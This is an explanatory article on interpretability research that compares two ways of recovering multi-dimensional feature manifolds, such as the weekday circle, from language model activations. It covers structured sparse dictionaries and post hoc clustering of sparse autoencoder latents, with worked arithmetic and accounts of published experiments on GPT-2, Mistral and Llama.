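# Recovering feature manifolds: training structured dictionaries or grouping sparse autoencoder latents afterwards

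## Features with several dimensions and the two ways to look for them

A feature manifold is a low-dimensional, often curved set of points that the values of one concept trace inside a neural network. The standard example is the days of the week, which lie in order around a circle inside several language models. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the numbers inside a trained network represent, have mostly described those numbers with single straight directions, but a single direction cannot represent a circle. To address this, they have either trained a tool whose basic units have several dimensions, or trained the usual tool, with its single directions, and then grouped the directions that belong together.

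### Activations, dictionaries and the ordinary sparse autoencoder

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called the token's activation. Image models compute activations for patches of an image in much the same way.

The individual numbers in an activation seldom have a clear meaning, so researchers look for directions in activation space instead. They usually assume the linear representation hypothesis, which *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) splits into two claims: every concept lies along a one-dimensional line, and an activation is the sum of a few of these many concepts. The paper disputes only the first claim. The second explains how a network can represent far more concepts than its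 activations have dimensions, which researchers call superposition.

A dictionary is the set of directions from which a sparse model rebuilds activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that finds a dictionary by learning to reproduce its own input. It has an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(E(x − c) + e)

x̂ = Dz + c

Here x is the activation, E and D are matrices, and c and e are learned offsets. The encoder multiplies the shifted activation by E, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. The result is the code z, whose entries are called latents. In the decoder's reconstruction x̂, each latent contributes its own column of D, called its decoder direction, scaled by the latent's value. The code is usually much longer than the activation. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 4,096-dimensional activations from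 Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, and the smaller SAEs had 32,768 latents.

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise a loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the latents, weighted by λ. Without this penalty, the SAE could spread every activation over thousands of latents, and none of them would need to represent anything in particular. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used this loss in early work on small language models.

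Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and put a hard limit into the encoder:

z = TopK(E(x − c)), with L = ‖x − x̂‖²

The TopK rule keeps the k largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero. An L1 penalty shrinks every positive latent towards zero, including those that the reconstruction needs at full size, and its coefficient λ controls the number of active latents only indirectly. TopK avoids this shrinkage and sets the number directly. An ordinary SAE, trained either way, has one decoder direction per latent and no loss term that groups related latents.

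### Feature manifolds and their two dimensions

Bhalla and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 420 prompts that name a time and a day, and recorded the last token's activation at layer 19. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. Projected onto these directions, the days of the week form a circle. Engels and colleagues had earlier found the same shape in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping SAE latents.

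Bhalla and colleagues also intervened on the activations to test whether the circle affects the model's output. They moved an activation in small steps from the average position of one day towards that of the next and let the model continue from there. The probabilities of the day names changed smoothly. This is good evidence that the output can follow the circle, but they used only one base prompt per concept, so the test shows less about how widely the model relies on it.

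On an ideal circle, the contribution of a day to the activation is

m(θ) = cos θ · u + sin θ · v

where u and v are perpendicular directions in activation space and consecutive days lie a seventh of a turn apart. One number, the angle θ, fixes the position, so the circle's intrinsic dimension is 1. Its points nevertheless need both u and v. The span dimension, meaning the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the whole set, is therefore 2. A helix has intrinsic dimension 1 and span dimension 3, and the surface of a sphere has 2 and 3.

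The gap between a feature's intrinsic dimension and the number of dimensions it occupies can be wider than that. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in the current line. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, so the intrinsic dimension is 1, but six principal components are needed to capture 95% of their variance. Gurnee and colleagues explain this as a compromise, since a straight line would leave neighbouring counts too hard to tell apart and 150 perpendicular directions would take up too much of the space.

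Under a definition from Engels and colleagues, the weekday circle is one feature with two dimensions rather than two ordinary features, one along u and one along v. They call a feature with several dimensions reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently of each other, or into parts that are never active together. The latitude and longitude of a place could be independent parts. Breeds of dog could be parts that are never active together, with one direction for each breed. The circle is not reducible in either way, because the value along u fixes the value along v up to its sign, and most points have a sizeable component along both.

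"Manifold" is a slightly loose term for these features. The strict definition from differential geometry requires a smooth continuum, but there are only seven days of the week. Bhalla and colleagues concede that the word is partly convention. They adopt the strict definition as a working assumption and leave open whether real activations satisfy it.

### An activation as a sum of points

A single activation carries many concepts at once. A word in a diary entry might call for a day, a year, a temperature and a good deal else. Bhalla and colleagues write this as an additive mixture of manifolds:

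x = Σ mᵢ, summed over the manifolds i in S

Each mᵢ is a point on manifold i, and S is the set of manifolds active for this input, a small fraction of the network's total. If every manifold is a ray, a single direction with a variable length, the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) starts from nearly the same model, in which each feature has its own subspace and is absent from most inputs.

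Nobody has shown that trained networks obey this hypothesis, and Bhalla and colleagues say they do not claim that networks do. The evidence from single concepts is mixed. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* reports tests on four ordered quantities, including bracket depth and indentation, in three models from the Gemma and Qwen families. The representations formed clean one-dimensional manifolds where the model can compute the quantity locally from the identity of the tokens. Where the task required combining information across positions or extracting meaning, they had more dimensions or no coherent shape.

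If the hypothesis holds even roughly, describing an activation requires finding which manifolds are active and where on each of them the activation lies. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that sparsity should apply only to the first task. Few manifolds should be active at a time, but all the coordinates on an active manifold should be free to take any value they need. An ordinary SAE applies sparsity to every latent alike, so a point on the weekday circle that uses two latents incurs a larger sparsity penalty, or uses more of the k allowed latents, than a point that uses one.

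### The two workflows

In structured training the researcher decides on the units before training. A block is a set of decoder directions that the model switches on or off as one unit. Fel and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Fix the number of directions in a block, b, and the number of blocks. Also set how many blocks may be active for one input, or how heavily the loss penalises active ones.
2. Train the model to rebuild activations as x̂ = Σ Dᵢzᵢ, where Dᵢ holds the b directions of block i and zᵢ holds its b coordinates. Sparsity applies to whole blocks, through the length of zᵢ.
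3. For each new activation, read the length of zᵢ as the presence of the feature. A length of zero means that it is absent.
4. Collect the contributions of one block over many inputs and plot them. If the block holds the weekdays, the points should form a circle, and a point's place on the circle gives the day.

The axes inside a block are arbitrary, because rotating the directions and the coordinates together leaves the block's contribution unchanged. The shape and relative positions of the points can therefore be interpreted, but a single coordinate has no meaning on its own.

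Post hoc grouping leaves the question of units until the end:

1. Train an ordinary SAE, or take one that already exists. For GPT-2, Engels and colleagues used SAEs that another researcher had trained for every layer.
2. Measure how strongly each pair of latents is related. Engels and colleagues used the cosine similarity of decoder directions, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Bhalla and colleagues worked mainly from co-activation, that is, from which latents are active on the same inputs.
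3. Treat the latents as the nodes of a graph, with the relations as links, and cut the graph into groups.
4. For each group, set all other latents to zero and decode. This gives the group's joint reconstruction, the sum of its decoder directions scaled by their latents. Skip the inputs on which no latent of the group is active.
5. Apply PCA to the joint reconstructions and look for a shape, by eye or with a numerical test.

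A group can be any size, so nobody has to guess a feature's dimension in advance. However, the method depends on which latents the SAE learned.

Much of the recent evidence on both workflows comes from Bhalla and colleagues and Fel and colleagues, two overlapping teams whose members mostly work at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the grouping work, reports clear successes but expresses doubt that post hoc processing is the most efficient route, and mentions new architectures in preparation. So the researchers who documented the weaknesses of grouping were also building the alternative. This doesn't justify dismissing their measurements, but it makes independent replication more valuable than usual.

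### Capture, shattering and dilution

How well grouping can work depends on how the ordinary SAE has divided a manifold among its latents. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three arrangements, and the weekday circle can illustrate each.

In capture, a small fixed set of latents spans the whole manifold and is active everywhere on it. For the days of the week, the same few latents would be active on every day, and their values would trace the circle. Formally, some set of latents, no larger than the span dimension, must jointly reconstruct every point on the manifold to within a small error ε. This size limit is slightly too strict for a circle, which spans two dimensions. Latents in an ordinary SAE are normally non-negative, so two of them reach only the wedge between their decoder directions, and a full circle around the origin takes at least three. Fel and colleagues avoid this problem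 by letting the coordinates within a block be negative.

In shattering, the opposite extreme, different latents cover separate regions of the manifold and are rarely active together. For the days of the week, one latent represents Monday, another Tuesday, and so on. Each latent is easy to label, but none indicates that the days form a cycle.

In dilution, many redundant, overlapping latents represent the manifold together, and no small set of them accounts for it. For example, several latents might be active for Tuesday, with some also active for Monday and others for Wednesday. The number of latents can be ten times the dimension of the space the manifold spans. Bhalla and colleagues place the SAEs they trained on Llama in this category.

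The reconstruction error can be low in all three cases, so the training loss is not enough to tell them apart. Co-activation is more informative. Latents that capture a manifold are active together, while latents that shatter it are active at different times. In dilution, some pairs are active together and others are not, which makes it hard to tell which latents belong to the group.

The character-count features studied by Gurnee and colleagues suggest that fragments can be useful if together they preserve the geometry. In a dictionary of 10 million features, ten followed the character count, with two or three active at a time, and together they reproduced the curve closely apart from mild kinks. Gurnee and colleagues consider the ten features and the curve two valid descriptions of the same object, but they complain that the features leave the researcher with many small pieces and interactions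 to track. Bhalla and colleagues also warn that changing one latent by itself may push the activation off the manifold instead of along it.

### Four questions for judging the approaches

One test of a method is whether it recovers geometry that researchers already know. On synthetic data, they build the manifolds themselves, so they can compare each true contribution with the recovered one. The usual score is R², the share of variance that a reconstruction explains, where 1 is perfect. In a real network, the true contributions are unknown, so the check is looser. For example, researchers can check whether the days of the week come out in calendar order.

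A circle found in the activations is of little use if the model computes with something else. One test of faithfulness replaces the activation with its reconstruction and measures how much the model's predictions worsen. How good the result looks depends heavily on the baseline. When Gao and colleagues substituted the output of an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4, the SAE scored 98.2% against a baseline that sets the activations to zero, but the loss rose to that of a language model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Steering, as in the weekday experiment, tests a single manifold more directly.

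Both methods make assumptions about the features they look for. A structured dictionary gives each block a fixed number of directions, so a feature that spans more directions will not fit. A block with four directions would lose part of the character-count curve, even though the curve's intrinsic dimension is 1. Grouping latents afterwards depends on how relatedness is measured. For instance, cosine similarity between decoder directions can miss latents that span the same circle at right angles.

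Structured training needs a new dictionary for every layer and every choice of block size, while grouping can start from an existing SAE. Reusing an SAE avoids repeating its training, and Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE on 40 billion tokens. But grouping also requires computing relations among tens of thousands or millions of latents, and researchers spend hours deciding which of the resulting groups are real.

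## A single circle: why ordinary training spreads one feature over many latents

The circle is the simplest case in which training an ordinary SAE can favour splitting a feature. Suppose an activation contains only a point on a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Two perpendicular directions, u and v, can reconstruct every point exactly if the latents may be negative. An ordinary SAE's latents are non-negative, but three directions 120° apart are enough, because every point lies between two neighbouring directions and is a non-negative mixture of them.

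Four directions at right angles (u, v, −u and −v) also rebuild the circle exactly, at the price of one more latent. The squared error is zero either way, so under an L1 penalty the sum of the latents determines which solution has the lower loss. Halfway between two directions 120° apart, both latents must equal 1, for a sum of 2. Halfway between two perpendicular directions, both equal 0.71 and the sum is 1.41. Closer neighbours cancel each other less, so the sum keeps falling as directions are added. Averaged over the circle, n evenly spaced directions need a sum of tan(π/n) ÷ (π/n):

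| Directions | Angle between neighbours | Largest L1 sum | Average L1 sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120° | 2.00 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 90° | 1.41 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 15° | 1.01 | 1.01 |

The sum cannot fall below 1 while the reconstruction stays exact. Going from 4 directions to 24 therefore reduces the penalty by about a fifth, and most of that reduction comes from going from 4 to 8.

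Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from such a circle and plotted the solutions for 4, 8 and 24 latents. With more latents, the decoder directions packed more tightly around the circle and each latent was active on a shorter arc. The total loss fell only slightly, as expected from the arithmetic, but it could keep falling until the circle had taken up dozens of latents.

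### Why a complete basis does not minimise the L1 loss

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a more general version of this effect. They fix a decoder D and ask for the best possible code a for each activation h:

minimise ½‖h − Da‖² + λ‖a‖₁

Their codes may be negative, so u and v alone can represent the whole circle. Because u and v are perpendicular, the problem separates into one small problem per coordinate: minimise ½(hⱼ − aⱼ)² + λ|aⱼ|. The solution is known as soft thresholding:

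aⱼ = sign(hⱼ) · max(|hⱼ| − λ, 0)

Every active coordinate thus falls short of its true value by λ. In the quarter of the circle where both coordinates are positive and larger than λ, the shortfalls add up to a residual r = λ(u + v), whose length is λ√2. With d perpendicular directions, the length is λ√d.

If we add a unit direction w to the dictionary, the best code leaves its coefficient at zero only if its overlap with the residual, |w · r|, is at most λ. For the diagonal w = (u + v)/√2, the overlap is λ√2, so giving w some weight reduces the squared error faster than it increases the penalty. The same holds for any direction in the subspace off the axes, on the part of the sphere where the signs match.

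When λ is 0.1, coding the point at 45° with u and v takes two codes of 0.607 and gives a loss of 0.131. Coding it with the diagonal takes a single code of 0.9 and gives a loss of 0.095. Points that don't use the diagonal keep their old loss, so the average loss over the circle falls, and {u, v} cannot be optimal for a larger dictionary. The same argument then applies to the gaps on either side of the diagonal, but the gain is smaller. At 22.5°, adding another direction lowers the loss from 0.102 to 0.095.

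This result concerns the lowest loss a decoder permits, which a trained encoder may not reach. Dalili and Mahdavi also assume one feature at a time, with activations spread uniformly over a sphere. The argument depends on the L1 penalty, because TopK does not shrink latents and so never produces the residual that makes room for the diagonal. This limits how much the result can explain, since the dilution that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama was an average over five kinds of SAE, only one of which used an L1 penalty.

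Dalili and Mahdavi have narrowed their claim. In the abstract of the first version, they wrote that the descent directions of the L1 objective "drive any trained dictionary into exactly that exponential regime", meaning a number of latents exponential in the feature's dimension. In the revised paper, they claim that adding non-basis directions can lower the loss under optimal codes even when a basis is available. The soft-thresholding argument supports the weaker claim. It proves that a path to lower loss exists, but not that gradient descent takes it, or how far.

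### Covering a feature with few active latents

TopK can still split a feature in another way, because it limits how many latents are active. In the extreme case, only one latent may be active for the circle. Suppose the error must also stay below 10% of the radius. A signed latent can reach any point on a line through the origin. A point at an angle δ from that line misses it by sin δ, so δ may be at most 5.7°. Each line therefore covers a sector about 11.5° wide on each side of the origin, and covering the circle takes 16 lines. A non-negative latent reaches only half of its line, so the circle needs 32 of them. Tightening the error to 1% multiplies these numbers by about ten. For the surface of a sphere in three dimensions, even the 10% limit requires at least 200 lines.

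Dalili and Mahdavi turn this into a general lower bound. Let a feature span d dimensions, let its points lie at distance t from the origin, and let at most k latents be active for it at once. If k is smaller than d, the number of directions N needed for an error of at most ε satisfies

N ≥ C · (t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

where C does not depend on ε. The exponent comes from a counting argument. N directions offer at most Nᵏ choices of k, and the flat span of each choice passes within ε of a share of the sphere proportional to (ε/t)^(d−k). To cover the whole sphere, Nᵏ must therefore be at least of the order of (t/ε)^(d−k), and taking the k-th root gives the bound. For the circle, with d = 2 and k = 1, the exponent is 1. Once k reaches d, a basis of d signed directions gives zero error and the problem disappears.

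Dalili and Mahdavi call d the intrinsic dimension, but in the terms used here it is the span dimension. Their bound assumes that the feature fills at least a patch of the sphere inside its subspace, so it does not cover a thin curve that winds through many dimensions. For a curve such as the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the number of single directions needed grows only in proportion to t/ε. For the days of the week, seven directions would cover the seven average positions with no error. The exponential growth is a concern for features with many intrinsic dimensions, but the familiar examples have one or two.

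The bound also weakens when several features share an activation. The tolerance ε then becomes ε + η + μst, where η is the noise, s is the number of active features and μ is the largest overlap between their subspaces. With five active features, an overlap of 0.05 and no noise, a tolerance of 10% of the radius rises to 35%, and the factor t/ε drops from 10 to about 3.

To test this directly, Dalili and Mahdavi trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents on synthetic activations, each the sum of four features out of 256. The features had between 1 and 16 dimensions. They then counted how many latents accounted for 90% of a feature's contribution. With 64 latents active per input, the SAE used about two latents per dimension, as if it had one for each sign. That came to 8 for a four-dimensional feature and 32 for a sixteen-dimensional one. With 32 active, the four-dimensional features still used 8,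 but the sixteen-dimensional features used 647 on average. At one active latent per dimension, a single sixteen-dimensional feature needs 16 of the 32, which leaves 16 for the other three features in the input.

So the fragmentation starts abruptly when the budget is too small, which fits the role of k in the bound. But the result was not the fine, accurate covering that the bound describes, since the variance explained within the sixteen-dimensional subspaces fell from 93% to 47%.

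### Competition between common manifolds and rare features

An SAE with latents to spare loses little by placing a few dozen on one circle. The cost arises when those latents could have represented something else. Michaud and colleagues model this trade-off by adapting a theory of neural-network scaling from Ari Brill. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The expected loss is then a sum over features:

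loss = Σ pᵢ · Lᵢ(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = N

Here pᵢ is the share of inputs on which feature i is present, nᵢ is the number of latents assigned to it, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the remaining loss on it. Training becomes the problem of dividing N latents among the features.

If every feature is a single direction that is either present or absent, each needs only one latent. An SAE with N latents then does best by giving one to each of the N most common features, and a larger SAE finds rarer ones. With a manifold, many additional latents can each reduce the loss further. To see when this matters, Michaud and colleagues assume that feature frequency falls with rank i as pᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α), and that the loss on each feature falls with the number of latents n assigned to it as Lᵢ(n) ∝ n^−β. If β is large, extra latents soon stop helping.

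At the optimum, one more latent must bring the same gain wherever it goes. That condition gives

nᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α)/(1+β)

If α is smaller than β, the exponent has magnitude below 1. A large share of the latents then goes to the many rare features, and the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, nearly all the latents go to the most common features as N grows, and the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, using ten times as many latents yields only five times as many features.

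A single manifold can take up most of an SAE's latents. Michaud and colleagues ran a numerical simulation in which only the most frequent feature was a manifold and each of the others needed a single latent. When β was far below α, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents went to the manifold.

### Estimates for real SAEs

Whether real SAEs are in that regime depends on α and β, and nobody knows either value. Michaud and colleagues estimated β by training SAEs on hollow spheres, which are sets of points at a fixed distance from the origin. Higher-dimensional spheres could take up at least 10,000 latents without a plateau, and β was roughly 0.05 in six to eight dimensions. A circle poses much less risk because, by the arithmetic above, the excess L1 sum falls as about the inverse square of the number of directions.

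They had only indirect evidence for α. The scaling exponents of language models, which might reflect how often features occur, range from 0.07 to 0.34. They also sorted the latents of some Gemma Scope SAEs, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, by how often they are active. The frequencies fell with slopes between 0.57 and 0.74, from which they inferred an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. This estimate deserves little weight, because the model defines the slope as 1 + α, so these slopes would seem to make α negative, which the model does not allow.

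But when Michaud and colleagues let the distance from the origin vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about 2d latents, one for each direction along each axis, or four for a circle. The same happened with JumpReLU, a variant of ReLU with a threshold for each latent. They consider this their most important result. Engels and colleagues saw features vary in strength in language models, so this geometry is probably the more realistic one.

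The encoder probably explains the plateau. The soft-thresholding argument implies that the diagonal should help at every radius, because the residual λ(u + v) is the same at all of them. But a ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. On a circle of fixed radius, that boundary can cut off a short arc. When the radius varies, a boundary that cuts off a short arc at radius 1 cuts off a much longer one at radius 2, so the latent is also active for strong inputs at the wrong angle. Dalili and Mahdavi's optimal codes are not restricted to flat boundaries.

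Trained dictionaries show no clear sign of massive tiling either. If thousands of latents shared a low-dimensional manifold, many decoder directions should have a near-parallel neighbour. Michaud and colleagues found no large share of such pairs in the Gemma Scope SAEs. Some of these SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents whose nearest neighbour had a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one they examined, those neighbours were dead (never active in over 250 million tokens). SAEs trained on the image model Inception-v1 had many more near-parallel pairs, but these could be duplicates rather than evidence of tiling. In published SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found clusters of decoder directions with a median of only about two latents per dimension.

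Michaud and colleagues leave the question open. They are also unsure what happens with manifolds that have few intrinsic dimensions but bend through many others, such as the character-count curve. The available evidence favours moderate redundancy over runaway tiling, at least for features that vary in strength.

### When a sparse decoder does capture a manifold

Bhalla and colleagues approach the problem from the opposite side and prove conditions under which splitting does not occur. Suppose that a manifold spans k dimensions, after subtracting any constant offset. Their theorem has three conditions:

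1. Some set of k decoder directions spans exactly the manifold's subspace.
2. The dictionary's coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two of its directions, is below 1/(2k − 1).
3. The SAE reconstructs the points of the manifold with a small error.

An idealised sparse decoder then captures the manifold, with an error of the same order as the SAE's.

The decoder is "idealised" in that it keeps the directions the SAE learned but replaces the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit. This procedure picks the direction that overlaps most with the activation, refits the coefficients of all directions picked so far, subtracts the result from the activation and repeats the search on the remainder. The limit on coherence ensures that, for a point on the manifold, the search always picks one of the k correct directions. An ordinary encoder computes its code in a single pass, without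 this guarantee.

For the circle, k is 2 and μ must be below 1/3, so the lines through any two decoder directions must be more than 70.5° apart. At most two lines in a plane can meet this condition. The perpendicular pair u and v meets it, and matching pursuit can reconstruct the whole circle from that pair because it allows negative coefficients. The two exact solutions with non-negative latents fail the condition because the three directions at 120° have an absolute cosine of 0.5, and the four at right angles include opposite pairs, which have an absolute cosine of 1.

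The theorem is compatible with Dalili and Mahdavi's L1 result because it assumes a suitable dictionary and does not address whether training produces one. Its conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a dictionary that violates them may still capture some manifolds. But the diagonal that lowers the L1 loss on the circle lies 45° from both u and v, and adding it raises the coherence to 0.71, more than twice the limit.

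## Clustering decoder directions: the weekday circle in GPT-2 and Mistral

Engels and colleagues introduced post hoc grouping in May 2024, in the first version of their paper, titled *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. They grouped the latents of ordinary SAEs by decoder direction and found days, months and years arranged in circles. Later researchers kept the general procedure but disputed its similarity measure, which assumes that latents for the same feature have similar decoder directions.

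### Two scores for a point cloud

Engels and colleagues needed to distinguish a two-dimensional feature from two one-dimensional features that happen to fall in the same cluster. A feature is reducible if it splits into independent parts or into parts that are never active together. Real activations seldom meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues turned each condition into a score.

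The separability index tests for independence:

S = min I(a; b), taken over all rotations

For a flat cloud of points, a and b are the two coordinates after rotation, and I is their mutual information, the number of bits learned about one coordinate by knowing the other. If some rotation makes the coordinates independent, the index is 0. Despite the index's name, a high value means that the feature is hard to separate. An idealised week, with seven equally likely points at the corners of a regular heptagon, scores 1.95 bits. Engels and colleagues regarded synthetic features that scored below 0.5 bits as probably separable.

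The mixture index tests for parts that are never active together:

M = max P(|v·f + c| < ε · √E[(v·f + c)²]), taken over all directions v and offsets c

Here f is a point in the cloud, and M is the largest share of points that a narrow, straight strip across the cloud can contain. The strip's width depends on ε, which was 0.1 for ranking clusters. If a feature has two equally common parts that lie on perpendicular axes and are never active together, a strip along one axis contains every point of one part, so M is at least 0.5. On a circle, the best strip runs along the edge and contains only 22% of the points if they are evenly spread, or two of the heptagon's seven corners (29%).

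An irreducible feature should therefore have a high S and a low M. Neither score measures whether the network uses the feature. Engels and colleagues also proposed a definition based on interventions, but it required a fixed set of prompts, so they could not use it to search for unknown features.

### From thousands of latents to a few circles

For GPT-2, they took about 25,000 latents from an SAE at layer 7 and measured the angle between every pair of decoder directions. They then applied spectral clustering, which cuts a graph into a chosen number of groups with weak links between them. They chose 1,000 groups, averaging about 25 latents each.

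Their SAEs for Mistral 7B had 65,536 latents each, too many for spectral clustering to be practical. Instead, they linked each latent to the two latents with the most similar decoder directions and deleted every link with a cosine similarity below 0.5. Each set of latents that remained connected became a cluster. At layer 8, this produced about 2,700 clusters of 2 to 1,000 latents each.

Before relying on clustering, Engels and colleagues tested it on synthetic data containing two circles in perpendicular planes. Spectral clustering correctly grouped the SAE's latents by plane, and decoding each cluster separately recovered the circles almost exactly. This was an easy case because each input contained only one circle and they set the number of clusters to two.

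Rebuilding activations from one cluster at a time and plotting them on the leading principal components revealed circles in both GPT-2 and Mistral. For the roughly 500 GPT-2 clusters examined, the plots showed three circles, representing the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century. For about 2,000 Mistral clusters, they showed circles only for the days and the months. The circle usually appeared in the second and third components, because the first varied with the feature's strength. The whole shape is therefore closer to a cone with a circular cross-section.

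In Mistral's circles of days and months, a representation of the weekend lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" lay between December and January. In a separate check on Mistral's activations, adding "very early" to a day moved its representation towards the previous day, and adding "very late" moved it towards the next. The positions between the days therefore have meaning, which would be hard to explain if the circle were only an arrangement of seven unrelated labels.

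Engels and colleagues had found the GPT-2 circles by eye, so they checked whether the two scores would also have identified them. They averaged each score over up to four planes per cluster and ranked all 1,000 clusters by S × (1 − M). The weekdays came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. When they instead ranked the clusters on each score separately and kept the worse of the two positions, the weekdays came 8th and the years 12th, but the months fell to 105th.

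The scores help decide which clusters to look at first, but they don't identify interpretable features by themselves. Several clusters with no known interpretation scored better than the weekdays. The averaging may also give cone-shaped features worse scores, because they look circular in only one of the planes.

The weekday cluster in Mistral also depends on the similarity threshold. Engels and colleagues repeated the clustering at other thresholds and measured how closely any resulting cluster matched the original. All the latents merged into one cluster at low thresholds, and each formed its own cluster at high thresholds. The weekday cluster appeared in a middle range, which they considered reasonably stable. Changing the number of neighbours per latent made little difference. However, a researcher looking for an unknown feature has no known cluster to compare against, and the threshold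 that works for weekdays may not work for another feature.

### Testing the circle on calendar arithmetic

To find out whether language models use these circles, Engels and colleagues gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". The prompts covered every combination of seven days with seven durations, and of twelve months with twelve durations.

| Model | Correct on weekdays (of 49) | Correct on months (of 144) |
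|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 did no better than guessing, which would give about 7 and 12 correct answers. It has the circles but cannot do the arithmetic, so the causal tests cover only Llama and Mistral.

For these tests, they located the circle with labelled examples instead of an SAE. They took the activations on the day or month token, kept the five leading principal components, and fitted a linear map, called a probe, from these to a circle with the days or months in order. They then moved the activation to a different day or month's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. If the model uses the circle, its answer should change to match the new day or month.

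They measured the change in logits, the scores from which a model computes its probabilities. The logit difference is the original answer's score minus the new answer's, so it is negative when the new answer scores higher. They ran 294 swaps for weekdays and 1,584 for months. In the early layers, moving the activation around the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from another prompt, and usually more effect than replacing all five principal components. The effect fell off around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day or month to the final token.

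Engels and colleagues also moved Mistral's activations to points inside and outside the circle. The model's answer depended on the angle, as expected if the angle encodes the day.

These results are strong evidence that the circle can carry the information the models need for calendar arithmetic, but they do not establish that the models normally depend on the circle alone. Engels and colleagues averaged out the rest of the activation because other parts of it might also encode the day.

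The results also don't test the clustering, since the probe came from labelled prompts. Engels and colleagues tested the clustering separately on the weekday task in Mistral. They fitted a probe within the plane where the weekday cluster at layer 8 had formed a circle, then repeated the swaps. The average logit difference was −2.01, which is 78% of the −2.58 obtained with the probe fitted to the layer's principal components.

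The probe in the cluster's plane also transferred better to other layers. When Engels and colleagues applied the layer 8 probes at layer 6, the ordinary probe stopped working, with a logit difference of 0.03, while the probe in the cluster's plane still reached −2.32. They suggest that the SAE may have found a truer feature, or at least a more robust one, than the ordinary probe did.

This is good evidence that clustering can find a plane the network uses. But the test covers one cluster in one model. It was also not fully unsupervised, because a person recognised the circle among about 2,000 plots and the probe needed labels to assign each day its place in the plane.

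### When similar directions identify a feature

Engels and colleagues argue that clustering by direction should work. If only two latents spanned an irreducible two-dimensional feature, both would have to be active together on many inputs, because otherwise the feature would be a mixture. The sparsity penalty discourages this, so training should add more latents in the same plane. Once the plane contains enough latents, each has a close neighbour, and chains of neighbours connect even latents on opposite sides of a circle into one cluster.

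The Mistral SAEs were especially likely to behave this way because their sparsity penalty used the square roots of the latents. This penalty discourages splitting a point between two latents even more strongly than L1 does.

How crowded the plane must be depends on the threshold. If the decoder directions are evenly spaced around a circle centred on the origin, neighbours have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 only when they are no more than 60° apart. The circle therefore needs at least six latents:

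| Latents on the circle | Cosine similarity of neighbours | Result at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | four separate latents |
| 5 | 0.31 | five separate latents |
| 6 | 0.50 | one cluster |
| 7 | 0.62 | one cluster |

Training may not produce that many latents. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on circles whose radius varied, the loss stopped improving at about four latents. Four latents at right angles represent such a circle well, but clustering by direction would split them into separate groups.

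The cone shape of the weekday feature may explain why clustering kept its latents together. If the feature's strength has its own direction, all the weekday latents probably share a component along it, which makes them more similar. Suppose this component accounts for half of each decoder direction's squared length. With four latents a quarter-turn apart around the cone, neighbouring latents then have a cosine similarity of 0.5 instead of 0, which keeps them in one cluster. In that case, the method would be grouping the latents mainly by their shared direction, and a circle without one would be much harder to find.

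Bhalla and colleagues object more broadly that the latents that capture a manifold can be nearly perpendicular, and that latents covering neighbouring stretches of it without overlapping need not have similar directions either. In their view, which latents belong to a manifold depends on which are active together. In their comparison on Llama, two measures based on co-activation separated known manifolds more cleanly than cosine similarity did.

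Decoder directions still partly predict which latents activate together. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometry of Concepts* that latents that activate together also have decoder directions that cluster together, far more than they would if the geometry were random. For example, latents for mathematics and code formed a separate region. But the result holds only at a coarse scale, and separating the weekdays from the months requires much finer distinctions.

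The AI Alignment Forum post *Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream* reports a more direct test on calendar latents. The researchers reduced the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents to two dimensions and clustered them by density. They found a cluster of latents for individual years, but none for weekdays or months. They had spent little time refining the method, and reducing hundreds of dimensions to two can easily distort a small group. The result therefore doesn't contradict Engels and colleagues, but it suggests that finding the weekday circle depends on the details of the clustering.

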